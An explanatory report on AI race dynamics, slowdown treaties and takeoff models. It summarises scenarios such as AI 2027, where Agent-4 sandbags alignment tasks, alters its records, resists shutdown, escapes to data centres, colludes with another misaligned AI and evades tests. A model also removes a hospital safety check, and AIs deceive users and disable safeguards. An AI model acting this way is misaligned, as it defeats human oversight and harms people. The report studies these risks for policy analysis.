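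Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through software. This would leave much less compute for a renewed race, but it would also make AI designs less transparent and increase the danger from algorithms leaking to secret projects. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but favours starting with software because a country can add chips later more easily than it can destroy them.

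Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new training method. The critic doubts that a government would put so much of its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous takeoff had begun. A country that depended less on AI might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage.

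One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that openness with a mutual threat would still be better than the present situation. The critic also questioned whether China would feel threatened enough to sign. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but thought the United States would then have more reason to.

The authors themselves see a substantial chance of failure. Kokotajlo gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A happens, and about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if it does. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites an estimate of about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. Its author estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake those in the deal or be on course to do so.

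Secret projects would have few chips. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that even a competent one would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal. But with fully public research, 38 percent of the progress made under the deal would leak in a usable form, according to *Five counterintuitive insights*. Strict secrecy would cut this to 7 percent but give the public almost none of the information needed to judge safety.

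The same author gives a ten-year slowdown that follows the scenario a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50 percent for a uniform limit on compute and 20 percent for no slowdown. The 95 percent figure assumes the deal holds, as it does in the scenario, so it is not the chance of success on the day countries sign.

### A full halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting progress earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

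The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "breaking point" for the point at which an enforcement policy stops working. As the compute requirement falls, more groups become able to violate an agreement.

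A halt would have to cover other countries as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China might hold off the next competitor for a couple of years. They would keep existing chips for safe uses, but acknowledge that this would let a country break out of the agreement quickly. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a breakout could take a decade or more. Dismantling them would also remove the growth in compute that shortens Gan's response window, but at a much higher economic cost.

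Plan A argues that a lasting halt wastes time that capable AI could spend on alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve alignment. Their halt would end only after alignment research had built up years of successes and experts agreed that its methods worked.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how such limits should end. None of the eight treaties or treaty pairs he surveys sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limits to expire could prepare to advance rapidly once they do.

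Finke would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest build of a leading data centre has taken so far. The notice would give rivals time to respond if a country withdrew openly, but a country planning to cheat would have no reason to give notice.

### Where things stand

The United States and China have started talking but announced nothing close to these agreements. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

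Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An incident channel could help the two governments interpret a suspected violation of a limit, but they have not yet agreed on any limit.

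Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown by American companies because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

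Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Firms could slow down independently, without an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would need to know about each other's unreleased AI models, and sharing that information directly could raise antitrust concerns. A government rule that limited every company would make a private agreement unnecessary.

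## What several frontier developers change if an AI is misaligned

Without a joint slowdown, a developer that finds signs of misalignment in its AI may have several rivals close behind. In the models so far, every rival adds danger. But a rival with a well-aligned AI might also expose or stop the leader's misaligned one. Which effect is larger depends on how often developers fail at alignment together and on what aligned AIs can do about misaligned ones.

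### Separate and shared failures

Suppose three developers each have a 20 percent chance of losing control of their AI, and a single loss of control would cause a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three keep control is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so the total risk is about 49 percent. If the failures always coincide, the total risk is 20 percent, the same as with one developer. Gan's three-company model adds the companies' hazards, which treats their failures as separate.

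Now suppose any AI still under control can stop the others, so a catastrophe happens only if all three developers fail. The risk is then 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, if their failures are independent, but still 20 percent if they always coincide.

| How the failures are related | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if all three must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| Half of each developer's cumulative hazard is shared | 36% | 11% |
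| Always coincide | 20% | 20% |

Safe AIs would probably stop a dangerous one only some of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that one or two of the three developers fail is 48 percent. Three developers are safer than one only if the remaining AIs prevent a catastrophe in more than 60 percent of those cases. If racing raised each developer's chance of failure to 30 percent, the remaining AIs would have to succeed about 73 percent of the time.

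Developers might fail together because they use the same methods. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes a future in which at least three developers are within six months of each other. Researchers move between them and details of new training methods leak, so rivals adopt each improvement within a few months. If one of those methods gave models hidden goals, the other developers' models could soon have hidden goals too.

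Copying a model is a more direct way for misalignment to spread between developers. A trailing developer that steals a model also gets any unintended goals it has, and distilling the model might pass on some of them.

Developers can also share blind spots. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, whose training can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest, except on a narrow range of questions. Any developer that trained and tested its models the same way could miss the same problem.

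Sharing safety methods can therefore make failures rarer but more likely to coincide. If sharing halved each developer's risk to 10 percent but made all failures coincide, the total risk would be 10 percent. Without sharing, the total risk would be 49 percent if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but only 0.8 percent if safe AIs can reliably stop dangerous ones. Sharing would therefore reduce the risk in the first case and increase it in the second. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo's team describe imagined companies, so we can't infer from their work how often real developers' models would fail in the same way.

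### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The crisis in *AI 2027* comes in September 2027, when OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Adding random noise to copies of it improves their results on some alignment tasks, as if the AI had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover.

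The evidence is inconclusive. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to its weaker predecessor, but a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 in October to continue, judging DeepCent too close behind for OpenBrain to stop. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. OpenBrain's leaders now persuade the president to refuse because they are winning.

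DeepCent's AI eventually recognises what OpenBrain's AI is doing, because it would do the same. But it is misaligned too, so it makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI instead of warning anyone. Each AI encourages its own country's military build-up, and the two then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs and kills almost everyone in 2030.

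In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches copies of Agent-4 contradicting each other, and shuts Agent-4 down. It then trains a new model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

The other American companies make it possible to recover because the government can shut down their AI projects and give OpenBrain their compute. It does this to the five companies closest behind OpenBrain, selling OpenBrain most of their compute and raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but doesn't slow down, for fear of falling further behind. It chooses an alignment method that promises quick results, and the method fails.

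A rival can detect a misaligned AI without being able to convince the people who control it. OpenBrain's new AI is aligned, and it warns the Americans that the Chinese one probably isn't. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse to let the Americans inspect their model, but they agree to run American-designed tests in their own data centres. The suspect AI is effectively in charge of security there, and the tests find no problem.

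Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible. They then set out to write a second ending in which humans stay in control, and looked for the most likely way that could happen from the same starting point. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't recommend many of the other decisions in that ending.

### Two rivals one month behind

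The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story of *AI 2027* by putting two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, one month behind OpenBrain and by having Agent-4 resist being shut down. Agent-4 doesn't resist in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo admits was a flaw.

At first, competition makes the companies less careful. OpenBrain gains speed by letting its AI reason in a form that humans can't read, and NeuroMorph quickly copies the technique. Elaris finds that the technique makes misbehaviour harder to catch, so it keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, but it falls further behind. Elaris eventually adopts unreadable reasoning too, and uses NeuroMorph's research to look inside the model and train it more safely.

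The companies also hurry to sell their models. One NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public reaction leads Congress to spend $1.5 billion on safety research. NeuroMorph also raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain's share stays at 3 percent.

After news leaks that researchers are concerned about Agent-4, NeuroMorph and Elaris merge. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. In a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the human experts can't be certain because Agent-4 has altered its records and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour.

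The government still orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 because the model is more likely than not to be misaligned. Having a close rival makes this easier, since the United States can switch to Elara-3 instead of going back to a much weaker model. The government then transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which puts 20 percent of its compute into alignment and control.

However, Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy starts working with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. DeepCent later freezes the stolen copy, but Agent-4 escapes to smaller data centres around the world. It then publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and offers to help dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, partly because they fear falling behind the United States. Having a close rival makes it easier to stop Agent-4 at OpenBrain, but other countries'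 fear of losing the race keeps it running elsewhere.

By December 2027, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI control weapons in several countries but estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. If they wait, Elara-3 will overtake them, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of space. Elara-3 and the White House accept. The public part of the deal is an arms control treaty that shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute for a few months. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, later enforces the treaty and a speed limit on AI development.

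All three endings include a bargain between AIs.

| Ending | AIs that make the deal | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Two misaligned AIs | Almost everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one | People survive, the American AI gets most of space, and a small group controls the AIs |
| Close American rivals | An aligned American AI and two misaligned ones | People survive but lose three quarters of space |

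### What a scenario can establish

A written scenario can show how one decision might lead to another and expose a gap in an earlier story, as the new version did with Agent-4's shutdown, but it can't show how likely the whole story is. If a scenario needed ten independent steps and each had an 80 percent chance, all ten would happen only about 11 percent of the time, though a similar ending could happen in other ways.

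The second scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AIs more persuasive, so comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of closer rivals either. The AI Futures Project says that Elaris succeeds partly because the scenario's lead writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The writer also thought the final deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

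Kokotajlo found the events in the scenarios a little too fast and too optimistic. He and his colleagues had already compared writing about superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenarios are therefore more useful for finding ways rivals could matter than for judging whether they make a catastrophe more likely.

### Can rivals restrain a misaligned AI?

The case for relying on rival developers as checks is strongest when they use different methods, because each additional developer then makes it more likely that at least one has an aligned AI. That AI could search for flaws too complicated for people to find. Telling the truth would give it an advantage, since a false story is harder to keep consistent. If people believed it, they could give it most of the available compute, which is how Elara-3 overtakes Agent-4 despite starting out less capable.

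Misaligned AIs have other advantages over aligned ones. An aligned AI may need permission to act, and it obeys laws that a misaligned one can ignore. In the scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps criminals so that governments will want its help to fight them. If attacking is easier than defending in even one important field, such as biological weapons, a misaligned AI could concentrate on that field.

The essay *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity* discusses Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that aligned AIs could compete for control as effectively as misaligned ones. But people might have to let the aligned AIs act at superhuman speed without waiting for instructions. Defending against one dangerous AI could then mean giving up control to others, and people would need to be very sure that those were aligned.

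Close rivals also leave a company less time to check its AI for misalignment. The week of tests in the scenario is about a quarter of OpenBrain's original one-month lead. A company that stopped to investigate every warning sign would soon lose its lead, so it has a reason to investigate only the worst. The AI Futures Project thinks competition also pushes companies to spend less of their compute on safety. It left most of this effect out of the scenario because OpenBrain already spends only 3 percent on safety in *AI 2027*. The scenario may therefore understate the danger of competition.

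On the other hand, companies with close rivals may release powerful models sooner to attract customers and investors. The AI Futures Project expects this to make the public and the government more aware of the danger. In the scenario, though, they learn of it partly through the hospital deaths, so the competition that leads to a response also causes the accident.

A rival AI might also prefer a deal to a conflict. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how AIs could keep such a deal without trusting each other. The AIs would jointly design a successor committed to enforcing the deal, then replace the old AIs and chips on both sides at the same pace. If a country broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as its rival.

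The same technique could help people enforce a fair treaty if they knew how to align the successor. In the scenarios, however, the AIs design the successor, and people can't check what it will do. Even an aligned AI might make concessions to avoid a war, as Elara-3 does. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, while the misaligned AIs tell their governments only about the arms control treaty. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government.

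### One superintelligence or many

If rivals develop at about the same speed, several superintelligences might exist at once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that this would probably be safer than having only one. In their example, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. A single superintelligence would therefore probably be misaligned, but about 10 percent of a large population would be aligned and could defend human interests. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

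The argument depends on having many AIs that differ from each other. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of aligning its AI, the chance that at least one AI is aligned is 27 percent with three developers, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty. If they all use the same flawed method, the chance stays at 10 percent however many developers there are.

Having one aligned AI doesn't guarantee safety either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that superintelligences might fight long wars in which people would be civilian casualties. If such wars were likely enough, a single superintelligence could be less risky than several.

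They also model whether a second superintelligence would survive. The first AI tries to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves, and it succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Whether the first AI ends up alone depends on the lag, which is how far behind the second AI starts, and on how long it takes to prepare an attack and a defence. If the lag is about 60 days and preparation takes about 6 days for an attack and 3 for a defence, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the chance of that is only about 0.3 percent.

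In this model, a leader that lets its rivals get closer makes several superintelligences more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would consider that safer, even though the leader also loses some of the time it could have used to respond to danger. Plan A would also spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios reports, but it would slow them down too.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the conditions for a single winner to be fairly common. The first AI may have a long head start, and small investments in cybersecurity tend to help attackers more than defenders, though larger ones may favour defenders. The outcome they consider safer may therefore be the less likely one unless people act to bring it about.

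Their model also assumes that AIs seek power and would attack if they could. A leader with a well-aligned AI that stayed under human control might choose not to attack anyone. Having several superintelligences therefore helps less the more reliably the leader can align its AI.

### Confusion among many decision-makers

In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a vote by ten people who have all seen the evidence. Hobbhahn expects a more confused situation, in which no single decision causes the catastrophe. Several companies, governments and militaries would act under pressure, each with a reasonable excuse for continuing. For example, a company might say that another country was racing, and a government might say its military would not let it stop.

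In this story, AI systems regularly deceive their users and try to switch off safeguards, but they are also very useful. Companies catch most of these failures, and no single failure seems bad enough to justify stopping. People therefore get used to warning signs like those that led OpenBrain's safety team to raise the alarm.

In the six months to three years before superintelligence, governments also face growing dangers of war, misuse and a seizure of power by a company or country. A government that suspects a rival of preparing an attack may pay less attention to signs that its own AI is misaligned. A misaligned AI could exploit this by emphasising the danger of losing the race.

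Hobbhahn thinks it extremely unlikely that a leading company would voluntarily pause or merge with another. Competitors cooperate more in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the merger of NeuroMorph and Elaris is an important part of the response. Anthropic's postponed training run is weak evidence against Hobbhahn's view, although it falls well short of a pause.

This is Hobbhahn's median scenario for how a catastrophe might happen, not for how AI development will go overall. Hobbhahn finds it unsatisfying because it doesn't make clear which danger to work on first. But it shows a weakness in the case for rivals as checks, since a rival's warning helps only if someone with the authority to act on it believes it is more than an attempt to slow a competitor down.

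### What players do in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AIs and respond to an unfolding crisis. The exercise can reveal disagreements that one person writing a scenario would not have imagined.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised the American president. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

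The players disagreed about slowing down. Those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, while those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive action.

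They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, because they could not tell whether the company really had AGI or whether China's schedule was realistic. A government that had to choose between two companies' AIs, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would need the same ability.

RAND has also run an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack and players again advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) summarises four runs of it. The crisis begins after people have lost control of the agents, so the exercise tests how a government would respond more than whether it would slow development beforehand.

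An earlier role-playing game gave more support to cooperation. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) reports that all players often needed to cooperate on safety to reach a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily when they began cooperating early or recognised a common threat, and such a threat could sometimes lead them to forgive earlier spying or sabotage. Similarly, Kokotajlo has quite often seen rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty in the AI Futures Project's exercises.

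These results depend on the rules, the players and the information they receive. The 2019 game's players often knew little about how technology executives make decisions. Telling every player about a common threat also removes much of the uncertainty that real governments would face. Girven says that RAND's exercises, which it has run 52 times with nine scenarios, are meant for preparedness, not prediction. Each lasts about two hours, so players can agree to a slowdown without maintaining it for months while a rival catches up.

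## How the length and shape of the takeoff change the results

How fast AI is improving affects how long a slowdown has to last and how far a rival can get in the meantime. Gan's main results all come from a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, but Gan also tried shorter and longer takeoffs. Racing is very dangerous in all of them, but a pause of a given length achieves much less when the takeoff is long.

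### What a six-month lead is worth

To turn a lead in months into a lead in capability, we need to know how capable a developer is at each date. In Gan's formula for progress, research productivity grows in proportion to 10^*F*, and the square root of compute grows in proportion to 2^(*t*/12), where *t* is the month. Moving the capability terms to one side gives

10^(−*F*) d*F* = *c* × 2^(*t*/12) d*t*,

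where *c* is a constant. Integrating from the start of the takeoff, and choosing *c* so that capability reaches 1 at month 18, gives

*F*(*t*) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)/(2^(18/12) − 1)].

At month 6, the fraction is 0.414/1.828, or 0.227, so *F* is −log₁₀(0.796), or 0.099. A follower six months behind on the same path is then just reaching the Automated Coder, where *F* is 0. The table repeats the calculation for later months. Its last column shows how much more productive research is with the leader's AI than with the follower's, for the same compute.

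| Leader's month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap | Leader's research advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 1.6 times |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 | 2.1 times |
| 18 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.706 | 5.1 times |

The lead is six months in every row, but the capability gap grows from about 0.10 to about 0.71. The leader covers a quarter of the index in its final month, so a one-month lead at the end is a larger capability gap than a six-month lead at month 12.

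When the leader finishes, the follower also still has most of the danger ahead of it. On Gan's assumptions, a follower at 0.294 has gone through only about 11 percent of the path's cumulative hazard, so it matters a lot whether the leader's finishing ends the danger for everyone.

In Gan's two-country model, a wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so it doesn't simply retrace the leader's path. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, or about 0.01 on the index when the gap is 0.10 and about 0.075 when it is 0.71. A leader that stopped late with a large lead would therefore lose part of it quickly.

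Doubling the length of the takeoff stretches its early part far more than its end. By the same formula, the second half of the index takes 2.9 months in an 18-month takeoff and only 4.1 months in a 36-month one, because the developer has much more compute by then. In the longer takeoff, a six-month lead still amounts to 0.60 of the index at the finish.

### Three companies in shorter and longer takeoffs

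Gan reruns the three-company race with takeoffs that last 9 to 36 months at full speed, meaning with half of all compute put into research. A head start has the same effect on a company's chance of winning the prize in every case, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month.

| Full-speed takeoff | Research share when racing | Takeoff when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
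|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7.0 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26.0 months | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39.2 months | 66% | 3.8% |

Companies race harder in short takeoffs because waiting benefits them less. At a research share of 50 percent, the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by about the same amount in both takeoffs, 11.0 percent in the 9-month one and 10.8 percent in the 18-month one. But the extra exposure to dangerous AI raises it by 6.4 percent in the 9-month takeoff and only 2.6 percent in the 18-month one, because a short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months. The net benefit of a month's delay in the 9-month takeoff is therefore about 4.6 percent, well below the hurdle, so the companies speed up until they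 reach the model's limit.

This also explains why racing carries slightly less risk in a 9-month takeoff than in a 12-month one. Companies put 95 percent of compute into research in both cases, but each month they save avoids more exposure in the shorter takeoff, so rushing adds less to the total risk.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would put half their compute into research, but for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength produces that result. Normally a company settles on a speed because going faster makes another month of delay more valuable, which discourages it from speeding up further. In the 9-month takeoff, the value of another month of delay peaks when 16 percent of compute goes to research and falls at higher shares. At 50 percent, a company that speeds up a little has even less reason to delay and keeps accelerating, while one that slows down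 a little has more reason to delay and keeps slowing. A 50 percent share is therefore worse for the company than any nearby share, and it would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can.

With the contest held fixed, the race is faster in a short takeoff, so the failed fit doesn't mean that short takeoffs have no race. The fit fails for a similar reason if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the full-speed hazard, because more of the danger then comes from exposure.

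Holding the contest fixed across takeoff lengths is a guess. Gan's companies compete over arrival dates, but customers might care more about how much better the winner's AI is. The last month covers about 0.35 of the index in a 9-month takeoff, 0.25 in an 18-month one and 0.20 in a 36-month one, so a month's lead might matter more in a short takeoff. That would widen the contrast between short and long takeoffs.

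A common rule lowers the risk by at least 62 percentage points at every takeoff length. But the best rule for the companies stretches a 9-month takeoff to 63 months, which a government worried about foreign rivals probably wouldn't allow. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the risk is 43 percent in the 36-month takeoff and 47 percent in the 18-month one. Takeoff length therefore affects the benefit of a short, binding delay much less than it affects how fast the companies race.

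### Pauses and agreements in a longer takeoff

Gan also doubles the length of the takeoff in the two-country model. The follower still starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. In the table, as in Gan's main results, the first arrival ends the danger in both countries.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if both countries race | 80% | 87% |
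| Risk with the best one-sided pause | 29% | 49% |
| Risk with a 24-month joint pause | 7% | 26% |
| Risk with a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Last month at which both support the pause | 18.9 | 19.1 |

A race is riskier in the longer takeoff because the follower becomes more dangerous. The leader's cumulative hazard is 1.39 in both takeoffs, by assumption. Subtracting it from the total leaves about 0.2 for the follower in the shorter takeoff and about 0.65 in the longer one. A longer race lets the follower get further before the leader finishes. It also widens the gap in safety knowledge, because the follower learns at half the leader's rate.

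The one-sided pause does worse partly because the leader can't pause for longer when the takeoff is longer. It can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, which adds two thirds to an 18-month takeoff but only a third to a 36-month one. A longer takeoff also gives the follower more time to get into danger after the leader restarts. If the leader pauses at the start and then goes at full speed, Gan's formula for progress implies that the leader needs another 11 months to finish in the 18-month takeoff and 26 in the 36-month one.

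The best time to pause also moves from the start of the takeoff to month 14.8. A leader that restarts after this later pause needs only about 14 more months to finish, so the follower spends less time close behind it at dangerous levels. This is probably a large part of why waiting is better. The later pause still comes very early in the growth of capability, when the leader has covered only about 8 percent of the capability index.

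A joint pause is less effective in the longer takeoff for a similar reason. After 36 months of accumulating compute, the leader can complete what would have been an 18-month takeoff in under four months, which leaves the follower little time to reach dangerous levels. The longer takeoff still takes about 11 months after the same pause, and the follower's AI accounts for 8.9 percentage points of the remaining 10.3 percent risk. If both countries do the same safety research during the pause, the total risk falls to 1.5 percent, almost the same as in the shorter takeoff.

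The last date at which the agreement can be supported barely moves because takeoff length has little effect on the response window. After 24 months of pausing, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months in the first case and 5.80 in the second. Compute grows equally fast in both cases, and Gan sets the follower's initial lag and catch-up time in advance. The payoffs in the agreement game are also the same, so the higher simulated risk doesn't change either country's willingness to cooperate. An agreement might therefore expire at about the same date but with much more danger still ahead.

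Matched safety research removes more risk in the longer takeoff, so it does more to sustain the agreement. With it, both countries would support the agreement until month 31.7, when the planned restart is too close for a secret advance to overtake the leader. In the shorter takeoff, support ends at month 25.5.

### Are fast takeoffs more dangerous in themselves?

These runs can't be used to answer that question because Gan sets the leader's full-speed risk at 75 percent for every takeoff length and adjusts the danger of each capability level to match. A 9-month takeoff therefore has much more hazard per month than a 36-month one, but the same total. Racing risk falls from 77 to 66 percent across the three-company table because companies choose to race less hard in longer takeoffs.

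Testing the effect of speed requires keeping the danger of each capability level fixed and changing only how quickly AI passes through it. Slowing down within a single takeoff does roughly this. When a common rule stretches Gan's 18-month takeoff to 30 months, the risk falls from 75 to 47 percent because safety research has more time. A takeoff that was slow for technical reasons might be safer in the same way.

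However, that depends on safety knowledge growing with calendar time. If it grows mainly with AI progress, as in EleutherAI's model, a naturally slow takeoff would bring the same dangers in the same order, only later. The AI Futures Project thinks faster takeoffs are riskier. That seems more likely than not, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### The strength of the feedback

Two takeoffs of the same length can differ greatly in shape. In Gan's model, the shape depends on how much research productivity rises between the two milestones. Gan assumes a tenfold rise. The table applies the same formula to an 18-month takeoff with no rise and with a hundredfold rise.

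| Rise in research productivity | Gap from a six-month lead at month 6 | Gap at month 18 | Time for the second half of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.45 | 6.8 months |
| Tenfold | 0.10 | 0.71 | 2.9 months |
| Hundredfold | 0.06 | 0.83 | 1.0 month |

Progress accelerates a little even without feedback because compute grows. Stronger feedback makes an early lead look smaller and a late one much larger. If three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the index, as Gan assumes, a hundredfold rise in the speed of progress would put that danger in a single month. Regulators would have 17 fairly quiet months beforehand, but might not have time to meet during that last month.

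The AI Futures Project measures feedback by *b*, the time each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before. In its December 2025 analysis, it estimates what *b* would be after AI has fully automated AI research, if research taste were the only thing still improving. This value depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

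In the median case *b* is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. But *b* is below 1 in 38 percent of the simulations, and 0.7 or less in 17 percent. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Five doublings, which make research 32 times as fast, then take about 22 months if *b* is 1.2 and about 8 months if it is 0.7. The next five take another 56 months in the first case and about six weeks in the second. In just under ten months, research would become about 1,000 times as fast if *b* is 0.7, but less than eight times as fast if *b* is 1.2.

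Real takeoffs would be faster than these values of *b* suggest, since compute and coding would improve too. In the simulations, fast takeoffs tend to come early. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly higher bar than the Automated Coder) in 2027, 35 percent have a *b* below about 0.7. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this pattern, because a later takeoff could be extremely fast if huge amounts of compute have accumulated by then.

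The effect of pacing before the takeoff begins also depends on the takeoff's shape. The AI Futures Project expects earlier limits to delay the Automated Coder by more than they lengthen the takeoff. If most of the danger falls in the last few months, much of the extra time would come too early to reduce exposure, although safety researchers could still use it.

### Why a lag on research models works harder in a fast takeoff

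A rule that makes companies do AI research with old models deprives them of the productivity newer models would add. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a nine-month lag imposed at month 9 would leave research about two thirds as productive as it would be with the newest models. Imposed at month 17, the lag would leave research only a quarter as productive. If better AI did not make research more productive, the lag would not reduce productivity at either date, because an old model would be as useful as a new one. If productivity rose a hundredfold, research at month 17 would be about a seventh as productive under the lag.

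The rule has less effect during most of a longer takeoff. Halfway through a 36-month takeoff, a nine-month-old model is only about 16 percent less productive than the newest one, compared with a third less halfway through the 18-month takeoff. The lag still has a large effect in the last month, because Gan's long takeoff also ends with a burst of progress.

These figures apply when the rule begins. Progress then slows, so old and new models differ less and the rule becomes less burdensome.

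The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept a lag because they would expect to lose little from it. In a fast takeoff, even a short wait could have a noticeable effect. At month 17 of Gan's path, a 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would cut research productivity by more than half. But in Gan's two-country model, a nine-month lag raised total risk by holding the leader back that late.

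### Forecasts of takeoff length

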